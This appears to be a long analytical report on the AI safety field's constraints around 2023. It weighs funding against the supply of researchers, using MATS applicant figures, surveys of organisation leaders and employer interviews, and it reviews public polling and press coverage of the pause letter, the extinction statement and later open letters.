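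For the first few months, people were scarcer than money. Even if each researcher had cost £300,000 a year including overheads, 30 of them would have cost £9 million, less than a tenth of the announced sum, although computing could use up much of the rest. But the shortage eased quickly. After almost eight months, the AI Safety Institute had begun testing advanced models before their release, and three months later it had more than 30 researchers. Holding the money back until researchers appeared would probably have prolonged the shortage, because many of them came for a well-resourced job that had not existed before.

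Money may do less for the field as a whole than the government's success in recruiting suggests. Few charities can offer researchers access to ministers and unreleased models. And some of the recruits would have worked on AI safety elsewhere, so hiring them moved researchers between organisations without adding any to the field.

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants are harder to use as a test. OpenAI named the program after its team working on the control of AI systems more capable than people, and offered $10 million for outside research in December 2023. The numbers of applications and awards are unconfirmed, and even a reliable count would not show whether OpenAI stopped making grants because it ran out of money or good proposals.

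### The price of a researcher

McAleese estimates that the AI companies the taskforce was competing with paid median salaries of $200,000 to $360,000, with Anthropic paying the most. Hobbhahn's package came to $100,000 to $200,000 per person per year, which had to cover computing and office space as well as pay. An organisation started on such a grant could not compete on salary for an experienced Anthropic engineer.

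Newcomers were far cheaper. MATS asked former scholars for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, and the average answer was $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 it then decided to pay. About a third would have come without a stipend. But these scholars already knew the programme had been worthwhile, and the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, so their answers understate what applicants in general would have needed. Rocket and colleagues knew of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher.

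These prices suggest two separate labour markets, with a surplus of beginners and a shortage of leading researchers. Beginners were competing for places that some of them would have taken unpaid, while a government with £100 million struggled to attract leading researchers. Funders could train beginners into experienced researchers, but that takes years, and companies could then hire them. By September 2024, three graduates of MATS's early rounds had told the programme in a survey that they worked on AI capabilities, including two who were helping with the main training of Anthropic's models. That is a small number, but fewer than half of the graduates had answered the survey, so there may have been more.

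### Applicants and places in 2025 and 2026

MATS has grown a great deal since 2023, and its applicant numbers have grown faster. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the number of places and mentors for its largest round so far. The applicant count for that round comes from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the same unsigned analysis.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2026 |
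|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 461 | 429 | 2,210 |
| Places | 60 | 63 | 120 |
| Mentors | 15 | 20 | 100 |
| Applicants per place | 7.7 | 6.8 | 18.4 |
| Places per mentor | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

In the last row, MATS had nearly seven times as many mentors in 2026 as in summer 2023 but only twice as many places. With four scholars per mentor, as in 2023, it would have had 400 places. MATS accepted every mentor who offered in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who offered for the winter 2026 round. A lack of people willing to mentor therefore no longer explains the size of the programme, though several mentors may now share a scholar and each may have less time to give.

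Places have also become more expensive. Each MATS trainee now receives a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food. For 120 people, the stipends and computing alone would cost about $5.2 million.

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that applications from would-be fellows were growing by 80% a year and applications from mentors by 120%, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 25%. At those rates, the number of fellowship applicants per researcher would double in about two years. Kidd concluded that the field should do more to encourage founders. Hobbhahn had said something similar in 2023, and both men run organisations of the kind they recommend.

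Other programmes have expanded too. The 2026 review of talent constraints forecast that AI safety fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 620 technical researchers in the field a year earlier, so the graduates would outnumber them by more than three to one, even if some people attend more than one fellowship. The field would have to grow much faster than it has to employ most of these graduates. Many fellowships nevertheless accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, and some left places empty, presumably because the remaining applicants did not meet their standard.

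Experienced professionals were also trying to enter AI safety. A recent set of interviews covered 18 of them, from fields including technology, law, government and healthcare, along with seven employers and recruitment specialists. The professionals had an average of 15 years of experience, and at least three had left secure, well-paid jobs. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and one employer regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to start. Still, some posts stayed empty for months, and one applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

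Employers in these interviews were often unsure how to judge experience from outside the field, and some would rather leave a post empty than make a bad hire. Others had met candidates who could not discuss what was on their CVs, or who had impressive careers but did poorly in work trials. The interviewers had found most of the professionals through an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences were probably overrepresented.

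### Why a count of applicants is not enough

Application totals are large partly because the same people apply repeatedly. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes hundreds of rejections for every fellowship, and *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships share letters of recommendation so that they stop reviewing the same candidates separately. If 2,000 people all apply to the same five programmes, and each programme has 200 places, every programme reports 2,000 applicants and rejects 90% of them. But if nobody takes more than one place, 1,000 people get in, half of all the applicants.

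The number of applicants also depends on how much work an application takes. MATS knew that its difficult questions put off some promising people, who are missing from its totals. A programme that replaced such questions with a short form could double its applications without any more researchers becoming interested in AI safety. Software that writes applications also raises the number by making it easier to apply.

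A falling acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, when it took about 7% of those who finished the application. Kidd took this as a sign of a rising standard and pointed to better coding scores and mentor ratings. Habryka, who has worked alongside many of the scholars in Berkeley, thought the typical participant had become worse. He argued that a prestigious route into well-paid machine learning jobs attracts people who are good at getting selected but have little interest in catastrophic risk. Kidd replied that most mentors now mainly want people who can run experiments well. They were looking at the same applicants but disagreed about which skills the field was short of, so they would still disagree if MATS published the scores of everyone it rejected.

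## What experts said in surveys and interviews

Employers should know more than most people about which skills AI safety lacks, because they see which jobs stay unfilled. Several groups have surveyed or interviewed employers, and the answers agree fairly well on the kind of person who is hard to find. These answers are much weaker evidence on whether the field needed people more than money.

### The Meta Coordination Forum survey of 2023

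The Meta Coordination Forum is a meeting of people who run effective altruism's community-building organisations. For the 2023 forum, three staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Justen, Base and Li, sent questions to 54 AI safety experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and Redwood Research. Of the 19 who replied, eight worked only on technical problems, eight only on governance, and three on both. Justen and colleagues warned readers not to take the answers as the opinion of the whole field, because they came from experts whom experienced staff at the Centre already knew well.

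Respondents rated how much more AI safety outreach they wanted to various groups. Information security experts, who could protect advanced models from theft, came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science, and then promising PhD students in machine learning. Governance specialists put current policymakers second, while technical researchers rated PhD students as highly as security experts. Many respondents also asked for people with recognised expertise and seniority. The demand for security skills has lasted. According to the May 2026 review of talent constraints, nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required them, and very few programmes taught them.

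The survey's heading for this part was "What talent is AI safety most bottlenecked by?", which assumes a shortage of talent. Someone who thought the field needed money more than new researchers could still have ranked security experts first. Respondents also had to allow for how hard each group was to reach, so a scarce group could score low because outreach to it seldom works.

Money came up only in other answers. When asked what was going badly in AI safety, at least one person said "too much funding". Other answers included unhelpful research, slow progress on evaluations, the slow pace of Congress, and a lack of technically impressive people who understood the risks. Nobody rated anyone else's suggestions, so the complaint about funding may be one person's opinion. It is also compatible with the LTFF's shortage that year, since a field can fund poor projects while good ones lack money.

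Respondents disagreed about how quickly to spend. About five thought the next few months were especially valuable for influencing policy, and four or five thought the same of the next year or two for the field as a whole. Supporters of faster spending pointed to the coming British summit and the American election, and expected more resources to be available later. About eight preferred a steadier pace because they expected good opportunities to continue for five to ten years, including other chances to influence policy, and thought the field was still immature. A funder who prefers the steadier pace will hold money back, and its applicants will face a shortage that more donations might not end.

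Justen and colleagues also asked what share of effective altruism's money and people should go to AI safety, on the assumption that it was then receiving 30%. Answers ranged from about 20% to 100%. A few respondents doubted that extra spending on AI safety was as effective as spending elsewhere. One, who considered good projects scarcer than money, suggested 25% because they were "not very excited about our current marginal use of resources", but wondered whether better uses might justify more than 30%.

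Although the Centre for Effective Altruism had chosen the respondents, a majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations that wanted to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand, which the collapse of FTX had damaged. The majority seems to have objected to the name more than to the ideas, since most respondents also thought that engaging with EA improved people's safety work by teaching them to reason carefully and set sensible priorities. Some, however, said it could make researchers look cultish or draw them into abstract, unproductive work. The governance specialists had the most to lose from an unpopular label because their work depends on persuading officials, and they were especially keen for the field to include many more people from outside EA.

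### What leaders would pay to keep a hire

80,000 Hours twice asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money they would need to make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. It published the answers in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Nearly 40 people took part each year. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum three different questions. The table gives the average answers.

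| Year | What respondents put a price on | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Losing a recent hire for three years | $1.3M | $8.2M |
| 2018 | Losing a recent hire for three years | $1.05M | $7.4M |
| 2024 | Hiring their second choice instead of their first | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Leaving the post empty | $272,000 | $1.45M |
| 2024 | A person of similar potential joining the movement for life | $2.0M | $7.3M |

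A few very large answers pull these averages up. In 2018, the median value given for a senior hire was $3 million, but nine of the 27 people who answered said $10 million or more. The median for a junior hire was $450,000, or $150,000 for each year lost, which is not absurd for someone whose work affects how a charity spends millions. The answers were also unstable. Between 2017 and 2018, the median for a senior hire tripled while the average fell, although 80,000 Hours described the two years' results as very similar.

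Leaders also rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much a lack of talent and a lack of money held back their organisations. In 2018 the averages were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for money. Many organisations gave neither constraint a high score.

The 2017 survey included another useful comparison. On average, leaders thought they would do 48% more good if their pool of good applicants doubled over three years, and 36% more if their funding doubled. In the formula for research output, these answers correspond roughly to:

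2^a = 1.36, so a ≈ 0.44 for money

2^b = 1.48, so b ≈ 0.57 for people

The comparison is rough, because doubling the applicants does not double the staff. Still, leaders who said they were short of talent expected extra money to help too, about three quarters as much as extra applicants.

One question in 2018 specifically about AI safety asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the movement who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million. The answers depend heavily on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined other grants on long-term risks that year, and others may have imagined global health funding decades later.

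Leaders were also more impatient for people than for money. The median respondent valued one good hire now as much as two in two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year, compared with 16% for donations. However, some respondents misunderstood the question and gave the second hire little value because their organisation had no use for two people with the same skills.

### Doubts about the figures

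80,000 Hours advised readers not to let these prices change their views much. Respondents had to think about giving up future donations, and might have named smaller sums if the money had come out of their existing budgets. Some had probably read the previous year's results, which could have influenced their answers. Only a minority of respondents worked on AI safety, and in 2018 three of the 37 worked for 80,000 Hours.

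In a later review, 80,000 Hours added that leaders can picture a colleague leaving more easily than they can picture all the ways of coping without them or all the uses of a large donation. Leaders may also have forgotten that losing an employee frees some of a manager's time. Putting a high value on an employee flatters both the employee and whoever hired them. But a charity that puts a very high value on its staff also tells donors that their gifts matter less, which creates some pressure to give lower values.

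The 2017 survey asked leaders of these organisations about raising salaries. One guessed that paying 50% more would bring in about 10% more hires and raise total costs by about 30%. For an organisation with a budget of $4 million that hires ten people a year, that would be $1.2 million a year for one extra hire. Another leader said that qualified people "just don't really exist". A third thought that plenty of people could eventually do the work, and that the difficulty was training them and coming to trust them. All three might have said they were short of talent, but a training grant could fix only the problem the third leader described.

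The 2024 questions separated several things that the old one had combined. On average, respondents valued a first-choice junior candidate at $89,000 more than the second choice, which is less than a year's salary in McAleese's examples. The median respondent put the value of hiring the second choice, rather than leaving the post empty, at $95,000. Rethink Priorities thought this might be about what the hire would cost, so leaving the post empty could make sense. On all three questions, median values for senior staff were four to five times those for junior staff, probably a bigger gap than the difference in their pay.

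The same organisations said they could use another $86 million over the next year before the cost-effectiveness of their extra spending halved. They were mainly community-building groups, so this is weak evidence about AI safety research in 2023, but it shows that leaders can value staff highly and still have good uses for more money.

Several participants complained that they had felt rushed because they had only 30 minutes for the whole survey. Rethink Priorities replied that respondents had given high prices under several wordings over the years. It suspected that, if the figures were misleading, respondents were more likely to have given answers they thought would look good than to have misunderstood the questions.

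### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In early 2024, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, to learn what kinds of researchers to train. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones, Kidd and colleagues) lists senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts among the interviewees. The project began as a test of the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders, which McAleese had also suspected. The interviews only partly supported that claim. It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than original ideas.

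They sorted researchers into three types.

- **Connectors** develop new ideas about how advanced AI might behave and link theory to experiments. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is one of their examples.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Ethan Perez of Anthropic is the main example.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by explaining the work to others.

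| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects to manage |
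| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | A preference for established lines of research |

Universities also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Hardly anyone else was looking for connectors, but many MATS applicants hoped to become one. One interviewee said there were many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but would rather see proposals that built on existing research than a lot of new theories. These accounts help explain how an able person could be turned down everywhere even though people in the field said they needed talent.

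The interviews also showed that small organisations were generally short of money, which is one reason they did not look for managers. In a discussion of the results, one of the interviewers wrote that many people had asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. At $200,000 a year each, 62 people would cost $12.4 million, more than a quarter of what McAleese counted from Open Philanthropy for the whole field in 2023. Hiring that many people would therefore also require a large grant. The interviewer thought a lack of managers was a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

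A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the table understated the need for managers, who were the team's most important hires at the time. The interviewer replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. An organisation may therefore want many more iterators than managers but still gain more from hiring one more manager than one more iterator, as in the earlier example where one extra mentor put four people to work.

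The shortage of managers is surprising, because management is a common skill. yams and colleagues found that organisations often succeeded in hiring amplifiers with little experience of AI safety, whereas an iterator from another field might need six months or more of training and a connector usually needed years. Even so, too few amplifiers were moving into the field. Better recruiting might have helped, and so might a greater willingness to hire outsiders, since many experienced professionals later described being turned away.

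Another reader thought that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The people who start new research organisations are often connectors, and no existing employer has a vacancy for them. The interviewers replied that they had deliberately said little about new organisations. Their results therefore aren't evidence against Hobbhahn's view that the field needed more founders.

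### The shortage of people who can supervise

John Teichman held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS at the end of 2025, and the results were published in 2026. The main problem the interviewees described was a lack of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Even organisations with enough money could take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before the quality of supervision fell, so they looked for people who could work almost alone from the start and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted. A few large organisations had room for more staff but could not get internal approval to hire them.

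Employers still wanted iterators, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more routine experiments. Experienced engineers were also getting more out of these systems, because they could recognise badly designed code that juniors tended to accept. In 2024 MATS had planned to select more iterators, since they were the easiest to train and place. If employers are right about automation, some of those iterators will have prepared for work that is disappearing. Teichman thought the 2024 findings were still broadly right, but he had not formally checked them.

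MATS has an interest in some of these conclusions. It runs a training programme, it asked for donations at the end of both reports, and the later report describes fellowships like its own as crucial for hiring. But its finding that employers cannot absorb junior researchers is easier to believe, because MATS mostly trains junior researchers and gains little from reporting this.

The May 2026 review of talent constraints reached the same conclusion about technical research and found similar gaps elsewhere. Organisations struggled to hire heads of operations, for instance, because candidates tended to have either experience or commitment to the field, but not both. Policy work seemed to need people who understood both the technology and government, but the most detailed public source on this was already three years old. The reviewer, who had been in the field for about four months, acknowledged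 relying heavily on a few sources, above all Kidd and MATS. The review's agreement with MATS about mentors therefore strengthens the evidence only slightly.

Even so, the shortage of senior people and managers is hard to dismiss. Management was among the skills that leaders most wanted in 2017 and 2018, and in 2024 they rated leadership and strategy 6.8 out of 7, the highest score for any skill. Different people asked these questions in different ways over eight years. But the respondents came from a small circle of organisations, and most answered anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell how many took part in more than one study.

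Nearly all of the experts were also employers or funders. They knew which posts they could not fill, but they had no reason to follow what happened to the people they rejected. A survey of people who lost their grants after FTX failed, or who left the field because they could not find work, might have given a very different picture of 2023.

None of these studies asked AI safety organisations in 2023 whether they would rather have their next hire or the money needed to employ that person. FAR AI's reply to Wentworth comes closest, but it is a single answer. MATS later found that mentors were scarce even where funding existed. This is better evidence for a shortage of people, but MATS did not report the salaries employers offered. A charity that cannot find a senior researcher while offering half of what Anthropic pays may be short of money as well as people.

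## What polls, open letters and press coverage show about public attention

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. By the end of May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk from AI alongside nuclear war. People who said after this that AI safety lacked public attention could still mean that few people thought the danger mattered much compared with other issues, but not that nobody had heard of it.

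### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The proposed pause would have applied only to the few developers able to train a model larger than GPT-4, which made it narrower than many headlines suggested. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep selling systems already on the market.

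The Decoder listed among the letter's signatories Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stability AI co-founder Emad Mostaque, and well-known researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Three DeepMind researchers also signed. The major American and British news organisations covered the letter within days. Critics said it overstated the risks and threatened research with large potential benefits. Others thought it too mild, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued in *Time* a week later for shutting down advanced AI development altogether.

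The Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, asked for much less. Its one-sentence statement of 30 May said only that the world should take the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war, without naming a policy or deadline. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept it short to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

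More than 300 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk by the first day. CIO Dive named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott of Microsoft among the signatories, and noted that nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face had signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed two Turing Award winners first, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had left Google at the start of the month to speak about the dangers of AI. None of the four executives had signed the call for a pause, which would have required their companies to give something up.

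The statement got a mixed reception. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether it was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is more relevant to the field's credibility than to how many people noticed the statement.

### How many Americans wanted AI to slow down

YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 American adults about the letter on 3 April, on its own initiative. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support one. The poll found that 69% supported a pause (41% strongly) and 13% opposed it.

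That wording gives only one side, as people pointed out at the time. YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April and randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the question: the original, one that didn't mention the letter, and one that added the critics' argument. Support ranged only from 57% to 61%, and about 330 people saw each version, too few to tell whether the differences were real. Support for the original wording was eight points lower than in the first poll, perhaps because the letter was no longer fresh news.

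*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports an April poll of 2,444 adults by Rethink Priorities, which used a more neutral question. The pollsters told respondents that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not. They estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

The most quoted figure came from a July YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, paid for by a new advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The press release was careless. It gives both 83% and 86% for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and the 72% and the 8% seem to come from different questions. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys,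 pairs the 72% with 12% who wanted faster development, and the 8% with 82% who wanted to "go slowly and deliberately".

The review also shows how much poll results depend on the answer choices offered. The table lists the review's figures for AIPI and the research company Public First alongside the April polls.

| Pollster | What respondents could choose | Slow or pause | Opposed, or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
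| YouGov, 3 April | Support or oppose a six-month pause, after hearing about the letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same choice, without the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Support or oppose a pause, after hearing both sides | 51% | 25% |
| AIPI | Slow development down or speed it up | 72% | 12% |
| AIPI | Support or oppose a legally enforced pause | 49% | 25% |
| Public First | Slow down, speed up or keep about the same pace | 33% | 11% |

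In the Public First poll, 39% chose to keep the same pace. AIPI's question didn't offer that option, so many of the people AIPI counted as wanting a slowdown may have been content with the current pace. AI Impacts warned that AIPI campaigns for caution, and that Public First and Rethink Priorities might have agendas too. But AIPI's sponsorship can't explain the general pattern, since more people supported a slower pace than a faster one in every poll, including those AIPI didn't sponsor.

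### Concern about AI, and how it ranked against other problems

The best evidence that opinion changed comes from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its survey panel from randomly chosen home addresses. Its *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports a survey of 11,201 adults from 31 July to 6 August 2023. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) presents these results alongside earlier ones.

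| Feeling about the growing use of AI in daily life | 2021 | December 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% |

After hardly moving for a year, concern rose by 14 points in about eight months. By August, nine in ten adults had heard at least a little about AI, and 33% had heard a lot, up from 26% in December. Greater familiarity alone doesn't explain the increase. In both surveys, people who had heard a lot about AI were less worried than those who had heard a little (31% against 39% in December, and 47% against 58% in August). Both groups became more worried, presumably because of something in the news during those months.

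Pew asked about AI in daily life, though, which is a different worry from extinction. It found that 61% of people aged 65 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 42% of those under 30. When YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, younger people were more concerned, with 60% of those under 30 at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those over 65. Anyone who cites Pew's 52% as support for preventing an AI catastrophe is therefore counting many people who were thinking about something else. AI Impacts found that the public's most prominent worries were misinformation, lost jobs and surveillance, while loss of control over AI was less prominent.

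YouGov found high levels of concern about human extinction from AI, but also from nearly every other cause it asked about. In its second April poll, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity. AI ranked fifth of nine causes, after nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. Earlier in the same poll, only 43% had said they were concerned about human extinction in general, even though it must be at least as likely as extinction from any one cause. YouGov concluded that mentioning a cause makes people more likely to say that it worries them.

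Elsey and Moss asked people to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, and 4% chose AI while 42% chose nuclear war. When asked about their daily lives, 72% said they worried about AI a little or not at all. Almost half expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in a January Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves.

Rethink Priorities repeated the question about worry on 2 and 3 June, days after the Center for AI Safety's statement. This self-funded poll of 2,407 adults comes closest to testing the statement's effect on public opinion. An estimated 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but daily worry had hardly changed. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen respondent from the earlier poll, where 50% would mean no difference.

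Respondents to the June poll also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%. The median in another survey was 1%. AI Impacts thought the public's real view must be well below 15%, since people rated several other dangers as greater. It also found three surveys in which between 6% and 22% of people said AI was already smarter than humans, so some respondents were probably guessing or had understood the question differently.

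Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, which avoids suggesting an answer. Fewer than 1% named AI in 2023, according to AI Impacts. AIPI acknowledged in a press release that AI mattered less to voters than other issues, even as it told politicians that most voters wanted a slowdown. Voters who support slowing AI but choose candidates based on food prices put little pressure on politicians to act.

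AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* had argued that the main difficulty was giving officials accurate beliefs, good options and help in acting on them, rather than getting people to care more about AI. The 2023 polls partly support this, because they suggest most voters would have supported a government that regulated AI. They don't show that voters would have punished a government that did nothing. Public support may be enough for a technical rule that few people outside the industry notice, but a law that costs large companies a lot of money probably needs more.

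### Searches before and after the letters

Google searches for extinction risk from AI rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and then fell back. The release of GPT-4, the two letters, Yudkowsky's article and Hinton's resignation all came within eleven weeks, so the search figures cannot show how much of the rise each caused.

Search interest in other subjects lasted better. After the burst of coverage in the spring, searches for algorithmic bias were 0.5 standard deviations higher than in the months between the release of ChatGPT and that burst. Searches for AI ethics were 1.0 higher and searches for copyright 1.3 higher, while searches for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. These figures measure changes relative to each subject's own variation, so they don't show which subject people searched for most.

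Pollsters' interest rose too. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which its editors kept up to date until January 2024, lists 45 good surveys going back several years. About 28 of them date from the first nine months of 2023.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing damage. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, recounts that *Nature*'s editors called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive. If the editors were right, the attention AI safety gained in 2023 came at the expense of people working on biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

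Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. One group read five items about existential risk, another five about immediate harms and a third five about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In later versions, participants also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

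The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. The last column shows the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 (3,000 Americans) | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
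| AI can cause existential harm | 3 (4,800 Americans) | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm would be serious | 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would be serious | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction. In the first experiment, they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, rather than distracting from them. The −0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that supports *Nature*'s editors. It only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. Respondents in every group of that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

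These experiments are good evidence of how readers feel a few minutes after seeing some headlines. However, a respondent can give every danger a high score, while a newspaper has one front page and a minister has time for a limited number of meetings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. It accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

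Grants partly show whether talk of extinction took money from work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. They gave no timetable, but the sum was two and a half times what the three main AI safety funders gave in 2023. These few grants rule out a collapse in the groups' funding that year, but they cannot show what the groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

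Some prominent critics of the extinction warnings also benefited from the debate. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers noticeably faster around the time of the letters.

### Donors and researchers

If AI safety had mainly lacked public attention, the attention it received in spring 2023 should have brought in new money and people. That summer, Wentworth had the impression that interest was growing among both donors and researchers. Applications to the LTFF had also more than doubled since late 2021, but ChatGPT's release and FTX's collapse came in the same period, and either could have led more people to apply.

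The MATS application rounds provide a cleaner comparison. The call for the summer round opened 17 days after the pause letter and drew 461 applications. The next round, whose applicants could also have read the extinction statement, drew 429. MATS cut its stipend by a quarter between the rounds, which may have put some people off, but the figures show no rush of new researchers into the field's best-known programme. Students who changed their degree because of something they read in May 2023 would have applied only years later.

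Donors responded even less visibly. By McAleese's count, grants from the main philanthropic funders fell from $117 million in 2022 to about $80 million in 2023, the year the public heard most about the danger. The one large increase came from the SFF, whose main donor had cared about AI risk for years. Attention may still have made some people willing to donate who had nobody to advise them, like the rich individuals who approached AI safety professors.

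In 2023, money probably helped AI safety gain public attention more than attention helped it raise money. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million six months before the extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute had received its cryptocurrency fortune two years before the pause letter. A one-sentence statement costs little to write, but somebody has to pay the people who spend weeks collecting signatures for it.

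### Attention in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, Gallup found Americans evenly divided over whether AI was a normal step in technology that would help people or a new kind of threat to society. AI had become familiar enough for people to take sides, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of warnings about extinction had not produced a lasting public movement. They wrote that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and reported that concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which has an interest in finding better campaign messages, and a rise in concern during a survey doesn't show that people would join a movement.

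The largest change came on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories had grown from 1,134 to 1,224 a day later, when Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories.

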